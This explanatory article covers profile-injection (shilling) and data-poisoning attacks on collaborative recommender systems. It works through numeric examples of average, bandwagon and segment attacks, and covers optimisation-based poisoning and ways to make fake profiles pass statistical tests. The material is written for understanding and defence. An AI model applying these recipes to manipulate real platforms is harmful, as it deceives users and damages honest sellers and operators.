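# Adversarial attacks on publicly accessible collaborative recommender systems and how they can be co-opted

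## What is a collaborative recommender, and why can outsiders influence it?

A recommender system is software that selects items a person is likely to want from a catalogue too large for anyone to search. Online shops use recommenders to suggest products, streaming services to suggest films and songs, and social platforms to order posts. Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the recorded behaviour of many people. Such a system can suggest a novel because readers with a similar history enjoyed it, without any information about its plot or genre.

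The main alternative to collaborative filtering is content-based filtering, which matches descriptions of items to descriptions of people. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) gives the example of Pandora, an internet radio service for which trained analysts scored each song on hundreds of musical characteristics. Collaborative filtering uses the public's ratings and purchases instead. It is generally more accurate, and it works for anything people can rate or buy. But because the public supplies the data behind every recommendation, anyone who wants to sell a book or hurt a competitor has a reason to supply some of it themselves.

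### The table and the ways to fill it

Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994), in *GroupLens*, described one of the first automated systems of this kind. It served Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion boards with more than 8,000 newsgroups. Readers scored articles from 1 to 5, and a server predicted how much each reader would like the articles he or she had not yet opened. They treated the task as filling in the gaps of a table, the user-item matrix, which has a row for each user, a column for each item and a rating in each filled cell. Here is an invented one for five readers and five novels:

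| Reader | *Dune* | *Solaris* | *Emma* | *Persuasion* | *Neuromancer* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Chloe | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Dev | 4 | – | 1 | – | 4 |
| Emil | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Real tables are far emptier. Sarwar, Karypis and colleagues noted in *Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Algorithms* that even an active customer of a large shop may have bought well under 1% of the catalogue. The recommender has to estimate the value at the question mark from the cells that are filled.

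One way is to compare rows. User-based nearest-neighbour methods measure how closely Ana's ratings rise and fall with each other reader's, on a scale from −1 to +1, and then average the opinions of the readers most like her. Ben and Dev are close to Ana and gave *Neuromancer* 5 and 4, so her predicted rating falls between those. Chloe's ratings run exactly opposite to Ana's, so in GroupLens her dislike of the book would have raised Ana's predicted rating. Later designers often dropped that feature. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, ignored negative correlations because in their experience these often led to suggestions that did not fit people's tastes.

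Item-based methods compare columns instead. Everyone who rated both *Neuromancer* and *Dune* gave them the same score, so the method treats the books as near neighbours and predicts from Ana's 5 for *Dune* that she will rate *Neuromancer* highly. The predicted rating is the average of Ana's ratings for similar books, weighted by similarity. Sarwar and colleagues wanted faster recommendations. Searching tens of millions of users for neighbours while a customer waits is slow, but relations between items change little, so a server can calculate them in advance. The change also affects outsiders, who can fill in every cell of a new row but can add only a few cells to an existing column.

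Matrix factorization, the approach that did best in the Netflix Prize (a public contest to predict film ratings), does without neighbours. It gives each user *u* a short vector of numbers, *p*ᵤ, and each item *i* another, *q*ᵢ. The estimated rating is the dot product of the two, which means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the results:

r̂ᵤᵢ = *q*ᵢ · *p*ᵤ

In practice, the system usually uses the dot product to predict only the part of a rating that averages do not explain. Suppose each vector has two entries, one that happens to track science fiction and one that tracks novels of manners. If Ana's vector is (1, −0.5) and *Neuromancer*'s is (1.2, −0.8), the dot product is 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6. Adding this to the book's average rating of 3 gives a predicted rating of 4.6.

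Nobody decides beforehand what the entries mean. In the most popular training procedure, the software goes through the known ratings one at a time, measures the error of each prediction and adjusts both vectors slightly to reduce it. A penalty on large values keeps the model from fitting the known ratings too closely. Koren and colleagues describe 20 to 100 entries per vector as typical. In the Netflix data, the leading entry separated lowbrow comedies and horror films from more serious films with strong female leads. Because the vectors are learned from the whole table, a new row of ratings can change predictions even for people who have little in common with whoever supplied it.

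Today's deep neural networks and sequence models predict a person's next click or play from the earlier ones. They use more complex formulas, but they still learn from the behaviour of many users.

### Ratings and traces of behaviour

A star rating is an explicit signal because the user states an opinion. Most activity on a platform leaves only implicit signals, such as clicks, plays and viewing time. In *Amazon.com Recommendations*, Linden, Smith and York observed that many shop recommenders relied on purchases and explicit ratings, but could also use the items a customer had viewed.

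Implicit signals are harder to interpret. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, by Hu, Koren and Volinsky, describes a television show recommender built from viewing records alone. These records contained no clear negative feedback, since a person who never watched a show may dislike it or may never have heard of it. Positive signals are noisy too, because a purchase may be a gift and a viewer may be asleep. Watching something more often also does not mean a stronger preference, as someone may watch a favourite film once and a pleasant series every week.

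Hu and colleagues therefore treated the numbers as a measure of confidence. Any viewing counts as a sign of liking, and its weight in training is 1 + α*r*, where *r* is the number of times the person watched the show and α is a constant set at 40. A show the person never watched gets a weight of 1 (as weak evidence of no interest), a show watched once gets 41, and a show watched twice gets 81. The rule is sensible for honest viewers, but it also lets anyone increase the weight of a recorded "like" with almost no effort by leaving a programme running on repeat.

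### Why the input is open

In most computer systems, a stranger who could change the output would count as an intruder. But Burke, Mobasher and colleagues wrote in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* that for recommenders "the whole point is to allow public access". The operator has little choice. The GroupLens server could not make predictions about an article that nobody had rated, and every new item on every platform starts out unrated. If an operator accepted opinions only from a few trusted reviewers, most of the ratings table would stay empty.

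The operator also has no facts to check an opinion against. A one-star rating of *Emma* looks the same whether the reader hated the novel or works for a rival publisher. *Toward trustworthy recommender systems*, a 2007 article on such attacks, calls publicly accessible recommenders a security problem because the operator cannot readily tell attackers from ordinary users.

Resnick and colleagues argued that readers have an incentive to rate truthfully, because false ratings would spoil the predictions those readers receive later. This incentive applies to people who use their accounts to find something to read, but not to someone who opens an account only to change what others see. GroupLens also gave ratings under a pseudonym the same weight as signed ones.

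A recommender can be open in three ways. Write access lets anyone add signals, read access lets anyone see the data, and code access lets anyone inspect the algorithm. A typical shop, a typical streaming service and Community Notes each combine these differently. Community Notes is a programme on the social network X in which volunteers write explanatory notes on posts and rate one another's notes. It uses a form of matrix factorization to decide which notes the public sees.

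| | Write access | Read access | Code access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | Wide: anyone can browse and open an account, though a purchase costs money | Partial: reviews, average ratings and product details are public, purchase histories are private | Closed, apart from published outlines of methods |
| Streaming service | Wide: any account holder adds signals by playing things | Slight: sometimes charts or play counts, but not individual histories | Closed, apart from published outlines of methods |
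| Community Notes | Conditional: accounts must meet X's entry requirements | Wide: X publishes notes and ratings under pseudonymous identifiers | Open: X publishes the ranking code |

Write access alone makes an attack possible, and the other two help an attacker plan it. Lam and Riedl pointed out that the Internet Movie Database shows the average rating of every film it lists, which an outsider can use as a guide to what a normal set of opinions looks like. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) makes a similar observation about Amazon, where anyone can collect product titles, images and descriptions by browsing or with a simple crawler.

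GroupLens was almost entirely open. It sent ratings over Usenet as ordinary articles that others could read, and anyone could write an alternative prediction server. Its designers hoped people would, since competing servers might produce better predictions.

### What an attacker wants, and how to measure success

A profile injection attack adds fake user profiles to change what a recommender suggests to other users. Researchers also call it a shilling attack, after the shill who poses as a satisfied customer. They class it as a kind of data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a system learns from. Each fake profile rates a target item, which the attacker wants to promote or demote, and usually some filler items, which make the profile resemble those of real users.

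A push attack aims to get a target item recommended more often, and a nuke attack aims to get it recommended less often. An author might push her own novel or nuke a competitor's. Some attackers instead try to make all the recommendations worse, so that people stop trusting the service. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) associates these general attacks with rival platforms, and attacks on particular items with individual sellers.

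Co-opting is the broader idea of making a recommender serve the aims of someone other than its operator and ordinary users. Fake profiles are one way to do this, but a thousand real fans who agree to play the same song all night from their own accounts may get a similar result.

Attack size is the number of fake profiles, usually expressed as a percentage of the number of genuine users. Lam and Riedl added 25 to 100 profiles to a film-rating data set with 7,463 users, an attack size of about 0.3% to 1.3%. The effort required also depends on the profile size, which is the number of items each fake user rates. A hundred profiles with ten ratings each take much less work than a hundred that rate the whole catalogue.

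For the effect, the older measure is prediction shift. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, define it for a user *u* and an item *i* as

Δᵤᵢ = *p*′ᵤᵢ − *p*ᵤᵢ

where *p* is the predicted rating before the attack and *p*′ the predicted rating after it. Averaging over all the users in the test gives the prediction shift for the item. A push attack should make it positive and a nuke attack negative.

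A large shift in a predicted rating may still not help the attacker. If an attack raises Ana's predicted rating for a book from 2 to 3.5, she will not see the book if her list has room for ten titles and ten others have predicted ratings above 4. Lam and Riedl found that half of all recommendation searches in the logs of MovieLens, the film recommender that their research group runs, ended within the first 40 films.

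Hit ratio is the share of users whose top-*N* list, the *N* items the system ranks highest for them, contains the target item. If a book is in the top ten for 50 of 10,000 users before an attack and for 900 afterwards, its hit ratio has risen from 0.5% to 9%. Experiments differ in which users they count. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* leaves out users who have already interacted with the target, since the attacker gains nothing by recommending it to them. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) counts only genuine users, so the attacker's own accounts cannot inflate the figure. A hit ratio after an attack means little without the figure from before it, because a popular item may already be on many lists.

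### Cheap identities

A dishonest reader with one account can do limited harm. A user-based system might average the opinions of Ana's 20 nearest neighbours, and one false opinion among 20 will seldom decide the result. But if that reader opens 30 accounts, gives each one tastes close to Ana's, and rates the same unknown novel 5 from every account, all 20 of Ana's nearest neighbours may be fake.

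Security researchers use the term Sybil accounts for multiple accounts that one party controls but that pose as separate people. These accounts are at the root of the problem because the methods described above count profiles rather than people. In GroupLens, for example, fixed pseudonyms let the server link ratings by the same reader, but did not help it detect when one reader used several pseudonyms.

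How much damage Sybil accounts can do therefore depends heavily on how much effort or money each account takes. Mobasher and colleagues distinguish knowledge cost, the effort of learning about the system and its users, from execution cost, the effort of entering the profiles and ratings. Software can do most of the entering, but they still counted execution cost because a site can limit how fast a new account builds up a profile, which favours attacks that need only a few short profiles. Lam and Riedl expected CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to stop automated sign-ups, to raise the cost of an attack considerably.

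An operator can go further and require a phone number or proof of purchase. Honest newcomers must then provide it too, and many will not bother just to rate a book. A shop that accepts ratings only from confirmed buyers should receive fewer false ones, but it will also have fewer ratings overall for its new and obscure items, where a few profiles can make up most of the evidence.

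## How do fake profiles change what other people are recommended?

A fake account that gives one book five stars and rates nothing else has almost no influence on a nearest-neighbour recommender. The rating may slightly raise the book's displayed average, but the account has too few rated items in common with other users to count as similar to any of them. To influence a user's recommendations, the attacker has to give the account ratings that resemble that user's, so most of the ratings in a fake profile are for items the attacker does not care about.

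### The parts of a fake profile

*Understanding Shilling Attacks and Their Detection Traits* (Sundar, Li and colleagues, 2020) divides a fake profile into four sets of items. The target item gets the highest possible rating in a push attack and the lowest in a nuke attack. The attacker chooses the selected items deliberately, for instance because many people have rated them. The attacker usually picks the filler items at random and leaves everything else unrated.

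The classic push attacks all give the target the top rating and differ in how they treat the other items:

| Attack | Selected items | Ratings for filler items | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Random values around the average of all ratings in the system | The overall average, at least roughly |
| Average | None | Random values around each item's own average | The average rating of every filler item |
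| Bandwagon | Best-sellers, all with the top rating | As in the random attack | Which items are popular |
| Segment | Favourites of one group of users, all with the top rating | The lowest rating, in the most effective version | What that group likes |
| Sampling | None | Copied from a real user | Complete profiles of real users |

The sampling attack goes back to the earliest work on the subject. *Promoting Recommendations* (O’Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre, 2002) described some of the first attack strategies against collaborative filtering. *Collaborative Recommendation: A Robustness Analysis*, a longer study by O’Mahony and co-authors two years later, separated robustness into accuracy and stability. Accuracy is how good the recommendations remain when some ratings are false, and stability is whether the predictions for targeted items stay the same under attack. A recommender can remain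 accurate but be unstable if the false ratings affect only a few items.

Copied profiles differ from real ones only in their rating of the target, so they proved convincingly that the systems were unstable, but they are a less convincing model of what attackers do. Burke and colleagues doubted that an outsider could match the real data so exactly, and Mobasher and colleagues judged the sampling attack the least practical of the attacks that earlier researchers had studied. However, O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, found that attacks could succeed even when the attacker knew little about the ratings. The bandwagon attack needs only a best-seller list, and Mobasher and colleagues found that it worked about as well against user-based filtering as the average attack did.

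Most of these attacks can be reversed to nuke an item, and a few exist mainly for that purpose. In the reverse bandwagon attack, the fake accounts give low ratings to the target and to items that are already widely disliked. In the love/hate attack, they give the target the lowest rating and randomly chosen filler items the highest, which requires no knowledge of the system. Sundar and colleagues describe the love/hate attack as surprisingly effective for nuking an item, but weaker when reversed to promote one.

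### How two fake readers move a prediction

The usual measure of similarity in user-based filtering is Pearson's correlation coefficient. For readers *u* and *v* it is

sim(*u*, *v*) = Σᵢ (*r*ᵤᵢ − *r̄*ᵤ)(*r*ᵥᵢ − *r̄*ᵥ) / √[ Σᵢ (*r*ᵤᵢ − *r̄*ᵤ)² × Σᵢ (*r*ᵥᵢ − *r̄*ᵥ)² ]

where the sums run over the items both have rated, *r*ᵤᵢ is *u*'s rating of item *i*, and *r̄*ᵤ is *u*'s average rating for those items. Because the formula subtracts each reader's average, a harsh reader and a generous one can still count as similar.

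The recommender then takes the *k* most similar people who have rated the item in question and predicts

*p*ᵤᵢ = *r̄*ᵤ + Σᵥ sim(*u*, *v*)(*r*ᵥᵢ − *r̄*ᵥ) / Σᵥ |sim(*u*, *v*)|

In this formula, each person's average covers everything they have rated. The prediction starts from *u*'s average and moves up or down according to whether the neighbours rated the item above or below their own averages, with more weight for closer neighbours.

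Suppose Ana and four other readers have rated four well-known novels. Three of the five readers have also rated a new novel, whose author wants to sell more copies. The last two rows show accounts the author has not yet opened.

| Reader | *Dune* | *Solaris* | *Emma* | *Persuasion* | New novel | Similarity to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | ? | |
| Faye | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.90 |
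| Gus | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Hana | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | – | 0.60 |
| Ivan | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | −1.00 |
| Fake 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Fake 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.95 |

Ana's four ratings average 3 and differ from that average by +2, +1, −2 and −1. Faye's ratings for the same books also average 3 and differ from it by +1, +2, −2 and −1. The products of the paired differences add up to 2 + 2 + 4 + 1 = 9. Each reader's squared differences add up to 10, so the similarity is 9 / √(10 × 10) = 0.90.

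Let the recommender use two neighbours. Before the attack these are Faye and Gus, because Hana has not rated the new novel and Ivan's taste is the opposite of Ana's. Faye's five ratings average 2.8, so her 2 for the new novel is 0.8 below her average. Gus's average 2.6, so his 1 is 1.6 below. Ana's predicted rating is

3 + [0.90 × (−0.8) + 0.80 × (−1.6)] / (0.90 + 0.80) = 3 − 2.00 / 1.70 ≈ 1.82

and the recommender will not suggest the book to her.

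The author now tries an average attack. The shop displays average ratings of 3.8, 3.6, 2.0 and 2.6 for the four well-known novels. The author opens an account, rounds these figures to 4, 4, 2 and 3, and gives the new novel a 5. The fake account's similarity to Ana is 5 / √(10 × 2.75) ≈ 0.95, which is higher than Faye's, so it pushes Gus out of the neighbourhood. Its five ratings average 3.6, which puts its 5 for the target 1.4 above average. The prediction becomes

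3 + [0.95 × 1.4 + 0.90 × (−0.8)] / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 3.33

A second fake account with the same ratings displaces Faye as well. Both neighbours now rate the novel 1.4 above their average, so the prediction for Ana is 3 + 1.4 = 4.40, a prediction shift of 2.58 points on a five-point scale.

The fake profile resembles Ana's more closely than any real reader's does, even though the author never saw her ratings. This is because averaging evens out individual quirks, such as Hana's fondness for *Persuasion*, and leaves the preferences that most readers share. The same profile doesn't change Ivan's recommendations, because his taste runs against the majority's and the recommender ignores negative similarities. In practice, attackers vary the ratings around the averages, since identical accounts would be easy to spot.

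### A test with a million ratings

Lam and Riedl tried random and average attacks on a much larger table from MovieLens, with 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. Later researchers have used their experiment as a starting point. They chose 22 target films, which had between 0 and 2,654 ratings each, and wrote two kinds of program to pose as users. A RandomBot drew its ratings from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.1, which matched the data as a whole. An AverageBot used each film's average rating as the mean and kept the same standard deviation.

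Every bot rated every film in the catalogue to get around a common refinement of the neighbour method. This refinement scales down the similarity between two users who have rated few items in common, because such a match could easily be luck. O'Mahony's group had already noticed that short fake profiles did badly against recommenders that used it.

Lam and Riedl ran 24 combinations: two algorithms, two kinds of bot, push and nuke attacks, and groups of 25, 50 or 100 bots. Besides prediction shift, they counted how many of the 22 targets appeared in a user's top 40 on average. Before any attack, the figure was 0.57 for user-based filtering and 0.24 for item-based filtering. The table gives the changes with 100 bots:

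| Attack | User-based: predicted rating | User-based: places in the top 40 | Item-based: predicted rating | Item-based: places in the top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, RandomBots | +0.830 | +1649% | +0.069 | +229% |
| Push, AverageBots | +1.300 | +1918% | +0.471 | +117% |
| Nuke, RandomBots | −0.759 | −32% | +0.092 | +333% |
| Nuke, AverageBots | −0.956 | −75% | −0.361 | −71% |

With user-based filtering, 100 bots raised the number of promoted films in a typical list of 40 by 1918%, from 0.57 to between 11 and 12. With item-based filtering, the same bots raised it only from 0.24 to about 0.52. A larger change in predictions does not always lead to more recommendations. Against item-based filtering, RandomBots put more promoted films in the lists than AverageBots did, while moving the average prediction far less. One nuke attack backfired and made its targets more visible, which Lam and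 Riedl could not fully explain.

Adding 25 AverageBots raised user-based predictions by 1.032 points, most of the 1.300-point rise produced by 100. The system used only 20 neighbours, so one reviewer suspected that the bots succeeded by crowding honest users out of a small group. Lam and Riedl repeated some of the tests with 500 neighbours and found very little difference, except that the larger neighbourhood was slightly easier to manipulate. Enlarging the group could not add many more honest opinions, because 18 of the 22 targets had fewer than 500 ratings before the attack.

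The operator might not notice any of this from the usual quality checks. One standard check is mean absolute error, the average gap between the ratings a system predicts and the ratings people give. No attack raised it by more than 0.023 points. The targets made up less than 1% of the films, so even large errors in their predictions barely changed the average. Lam and Riedl still thought the evidence didn't settle whether such checks can reveal an attack, because researchers often treat equally small changes as significant when they compare algorithms. The bots were also easy to find by other means, since few real people rate 3,404 films.

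Real users may then add to the effect. Lam and Riedl cite an earlier experiment on MovieLens in which people who saw a manipulated prediction tended to rate the film closer to it. If that holds during an attack, some real users will also rate the film too highly, and their ratings will remain after the operator deletes the fake profiles.

Later work used smaller profiles. Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, report that the average attack works well with few fillers, while the random attack usually needs a rating for every item. When Sundar and colleagues tried a random attack on a smaller MovieLens data set with 943 users, however, adding fillers could reduce the number of people who saw the target, apparently because the longer profiles looked less like real ones. Part of the disagreement is probably due to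 how recommenders treat small overlaps between profiles, since a system that discounts them favours long profiles. The number of accounts had a more predictable effect. In Sundar and colleagues' test, the target film, which had an average rating of 1.9 and had appeared in nobody's top 40, reached more people as the attack grew from 1% to 7% of the user base.

### Why item-based filtering resisted

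Item-based filtering takes a weighted average of Ana's own ratings:

*p*ᵤᵢ = Σⱼ sim(*i*, *j*) *r*ᵤⱼ / Σⱼ sim(*i*, *j*)

Here *j* runs over the films Ana has rated that are most similar to *i*. The ratings in the formula are all Ana's, so a fake account can only change which films count as similar. The average also cannot exceed Ana's highest rating among those films. An attacker who wants a prediction of 5 must therefore make the target resemble films that Ana loved, without making it resemble films she disliked.

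That is hard with general-purpose profiles, because fake accounts cannot remove the genuine ratings from a film's column. Adjusted cosine, the common similarity measure for items, makes it harder. For each user who has rated both films, it multiplies the two ratings' deviations from that user's average, then sums these products and scales the total to lie between −1 and +1. An AverageBot whose ratings average about 3.6 might give the target 5 and a well-liked film 4, which adds 1.4 × 0.4 = 0.56 to the total for that pair. It adds about as much for every other film with the same average, whatever its genre. The bots therefore make the target weakly similar to hundreds of well-liked films, but not strongly similar to any of them.

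### Aiming at one group of users

A fake profile designed to attack item-based filtering has to raise the target item's similarity to particular other items. Burke and colleagues first considered doing this for one person at a time, using profiles that rate the target the same as that person's favourites. This worked in a small example, but an attacker would need to know what each person liked and build a new set of profiles for each of them.

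Mobasher and colleagues first envisioned a segment attack in which an author would promote her own book to readers of a genre and demote competing titles at the same time. But a profile that gives low ratings to popular fantasy novels does not resemble a fantasy fan's, so a user-based system would never match it with the intended audience. They settled on a simpler design without the demotion. The fake profile gives the top rating to the target and a few favourites of the chosen group, and the lowest rating to the fillers.

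The low ratings help by lowering the fake user's average. Suppose a profile gives 5 to the target and three horror films, and 1 to sixteen other films. Its average rating is 1.8, so each 5 is 3.2 above the average and each 1 is 0.8 below it. When the target is paired with any of the horror films, the profile adds 3.2 × 3.2 = 10.24 to the adjusted cosine total, about eighteen times the AverageBot's 0.56. When the target is paired with any of the other films, it adds 3.2 × (−0.8) = −2.56, which lowers their similarity.

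Mobasher and colleagues tested the idea on the smaller MovieLens data set, which has 1,682 films and 100,000 ratings. Their segment was users who had given a 4 or 5 to at least three of five films: *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. Against item-based filtering, the attack shifted predictions for these users more than the average attack did, although it required less knowledge. Fans of Harrison Ford's films were similarly vulnerable. The effect weakened when the researchers loosened the definition of the segment, but it remained strong for users who had liked only two of the horror films.

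Williams and colleagues found that fake profiles equal to 1% of the user base, or about ten accounts, raised item-based predictions for the horror fans by 0.6 points. The effect across all users looked unremarkable, but an attacker promoting a horror film mainly needs to influence horror fans. The same profiles affected user-based filtering even more. The evidence therefore still favours item-based filtering, as Lam and Riedl had recommended, but it is not a sufficient defence.

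### Rarely rated items and later systems

In Lam and Riedl's test of 100 AverageBots against user-based filtering, the films with the fewest genuine ratings gained the most top-40 places, and the number of ratings explained 87% of the variation in places gained. A likely reason is that the prediction formula uses only neighbours who have rated the item, so fake profiles face little competition when few genuine users have rated it. The pattern did not appear with item-based filtering, and the number of ratings was a poor guide to prediction shift under either method.

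New releases are the obvious targets, since their makers also have the strongest motive to promote them. Lam and Riedl searched the MovieLens ratings for signs that people were shilling new films and found none. Their study was prompted in part by a long-standing user who was convinced that this happened frequently.

Few large platforms now depend on simple neighbour formulas, and the results above may not apply to other methods. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* uses theory and experiments to show that common nearest-neighbour algorithms can be highly susceptible to manipulation, while two other families of algorithm are relatively robust. The closest comparison for matrix factorization is *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (Shams and Leith, 2023). Shams and Leith grouped users into clusters with similar tastes and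 aimed fake profiles at one cluster. The profiles resembled those of an average attack, with filler ratings based on that cluster's averages.

Shams and Leith updated one set of vectors at a time to see how the damage spreads. When they held the item vectors fixed and recalculated the user vectors, the fake profiles did not change any genuine user's vector, because that vector depends only on the user's own ratings and the items they rated. Fake profiles could still shift the average vector of a cluster they joined, but only if they were numerous compared with its genuine members. When Shams and Leith held the user vectors fixed and recalculated the item vectors, the target item's vector changed markedly, because it depends on everyone who rated the item, including the fake profiles. This change then affects the prediction for every genuine user.

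Fake ratings have more effect on an item that has few genuine ratings. Suppose, for simplicity, that each vector is a single number, every user in the cluster has the value 1, and training applies no penalty on large values. The target's value is then the average of its ratings. If five real users gave it a 2 and ten fakes give it a 5, the average rises from 2 to 4. If 500 real users gave it a 2, the same ten fakes raise it only to 2.06. Shams and Leith found the same tendency in two real data sets, where items with few ratings from the targeted cluster were the easiest to move.

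If the outcome of an attack depends mainly on how many genuine people in the relevant group have rated the target item, a few dozen fake accounts could be enough to change how a new or obscure item is recommended, even on a very large service. Published attacks look impractical at that scale when their sizes are read as percentages of users, because 1% is about ten accounts in the small MovieLens data set but a million on a service with 100 million users. The percentage is a better guide to how hard it is to change how a well-known item is recommended.

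The experiments also share the generous assumption that the recommender accepts every fake rating at face value, so their results apply less to systems that screen accounts or learn mostly from clicks and viewing time. Where fake ratings get through, simple profiles are hard to beat. Shams and Leith note that in two earlier studies, profiles optimised with detailed knowledge of the system did only slightly better than standard ones.

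## How do attackers calculate more effective profiles?

Hand-made profiles follow the same rule for every target. An average attack for an obscure cookbook uses the same kind of fillers as one for a best-selling thriller, although a different choice might promote the cookbook far more effectively. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have increasingly left that choice to an optimisation program, which tests fake profiles on a copy of the recommender and keeps adjusting them as long as the changes help the target. The profiles' effect on the real system depends largely on how closely the copy resembles it.

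### Training inside the search

Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, state the task as one optimisation nested inside another. Let *X* be the table of genuine users, *F* the fake rows, and θ all the numbers the recommender learns, such as its user and item vectors. The attacker wants

the *F* that minimises *A*(θ\*), where θ\* is the θ that minimises *T*(θ; *X*, *F*)

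*T* is the error that ordinary training reduces. *A* is the attacker's loss, which falls as genuine users' predicted scores for the target rise relative to their scores for other items. In most modern recommenders, the fake rows affect *A* only by changing the trained parameters θ\*, so the attacker can't tell how well a set of profiles works without training a recommender on it.

Attackers cannot try every possible set of fake profiles. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks with 60 fake accounts that could each click on up to 38 films from a catalogue of 3,232. That leaves up to 2,280 clicks to choose, and by the paper's rough counting method, the number of combinations has about 8,000 digits. It is also hard to improve the profiles in small steps, because a click either happens or doesn't.

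### An example with one number per item

Matrix factorization is a good place to see what the program calculates. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, started from the fact that once training has finished, changing any one vector while the others stay fixed can only make the fit worse. If every vector is a single number, this condition fixes the target item's number, *q*:

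*q* = Σᵤ *p*ᵤ*r*ᵤ / (Σᵤ *p*ᵤ² + λ)

The sums run over everyone who rated the item, *p*ᵤ is the user's number, *r*ᵤ is that user's rating minus the average, and λ is the penalty on large values. Suppose λ is 1, every user has the number 1, genuine users give the item an average rating (*r* = 0), and each fake account rates it two points above average (*r* = 2).

| Genuine raters | Fake raters | Calculation | *q* |
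|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 / (9 + 1) | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 / (10 + 1) | 0.18 |
| 9 | 5 | 10 / (14 + 1) | 0.67 |
| 99 | 5 | 10 / (104 + 1) | 0.095 |

Since a genuine user's number is 1, the predicted rating rises by *q* points. Five fake profiles raise it by two thirds of a point when nine people have rated the item, and by less than a tenth of a point when 99 have.

The formula also gives the slope, *p* / (Σ*p*² + λ), which is how much *q* changes when a fake user's rating rises by one point. The slope is 1/11 in the second row of the table and 1/105 in the last. An attacker can calculate it without retraining the model. Li and colleagues used the same expression for longer vectors, with a matrix inverse in place of the division.

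The fake user's number has been 1 so far, but the attacker can influence it through the fillers. By the same reasoning, a user's number is the sum of (item number × centred rating) divided by (the sum of squared item numbers + λ). If an account rates only the target, and the target's number starts at 0, the account's number is also 0 and it has no effect. The attacker can avoid this by also rating a filler whose number is 1 and which has so many ratings that one more barely changes that number. With λ = 1, rating the filler two points above average gives the fake user 2 / (1 + 1) = 1, the value in the table.

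Sixteen fillers with the number 0.5, all rated two points above average, give the fake user a *p* of 16 / (4 + 1) = 3.2. One such account raises the target's *q* to 6.4 / (9 + 10.24 + 1) ≈ 0.32, compared with 0.18 before. An account with a *p* of 5 would raise *q* to only 10 / (9 + 25 + 1) ≈ 0.29, because *p* is squared in the denominator. The best fillers therefore depend on who has already rated the target, which the hand-made recipes ignore.

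### Following the slope

Each fake profile has dozens of entries, and there are thousands of items to choose from, so nobody can find the best fillers by hand. Attackers usually use gradient descent instead. The program treats every cell of the fake rows as a continuous number and calculates how changing it would affect the attacker's loss. It then adjusts all the cells slightly to reduce the loss, retrains the model and repeats. Finally, it turns the results back into valid profiles by rounding them or by keeping only the highest-scoring items for each account.

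Li and colleagues let their program adjust the ratings, but picked the items for each fake user at random. They gave the attacker complete knowledge of the ratings, the algorithm and its settings, following the cryptographic principle that designers should assume the enemy knows the system. In tests on MovieLens data with 20 million ratings by 138,000 users, the attack moved the predicted ratings of a chosen film further than fake users with purely random items and ratings did. This baseline is weak, since even the hand-made random attack centres its ratings on the real average.

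The strongest profiles were also conspicuous. A standard statistical test showed that the fake users' choice of films differed from that of genuine users. Li and colleagues then added a term that pulled each fake rating towards the film's real average and kept the spread realistic. The new profiles passed the test and were only slightly less effective.

Tang and colleagues found that four earlier attacks calculated only part of the slope. A fake click can affect the attacker's loss directly, through the prediction formula, or indirectly, by changing what the model learns. The earlier attacks left out the indirect effect, which in many models is the only one. Including it takes a lot of memory and computation, because the program has to store the model's state at every training step and work backwards through all of them.

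In a small artificial test with 900 genuine users, 100 fake ones and 300 items, working back through all 100 training steps put the target in the top ten for 56.8% of users, while working back through only about five steps did so for 36.8%. But when Tang and colleagues used a neural network as the model, the exact slope did slightly worse than an approximate one, perhaps because a little noise helps the search escape poor solutions.

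### Other ways around the retraining

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if its data changed slightly, using the slopes of the training error at the model's current solution. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) applies influence functions to matrix factorization to identify the genuine users who most influence recommendations of a target item.

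Attacks that use generative models prioritize making fake profiles realistic. Xie and colleagues describe AUSH, an attack in which one neural network writes fake profiles and a competing network tries to tell them from real ones. According to the paper on Leg-UP, a successor, AUSH trained its profile-writing network on an indirect goal that was only loosely tied to reconstructing the user data it worked from. Leg-UP added a stand-in recommender to the training, which made the attack more effective.

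*PoisonRec* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses reinforcement learning: a program adds fake behaviour to the recommender, receives a reward that depends on the result, and becomes more likely to repeat choices that led to higher rewards. To make a large catalogue manageable, the program picks an item through a series of two-way decisions in a binary tree. It works without slopes or knowledge of the recommender's algorithm, and Song and colleagues report good results against eight recommendation algorithms on four data sets.

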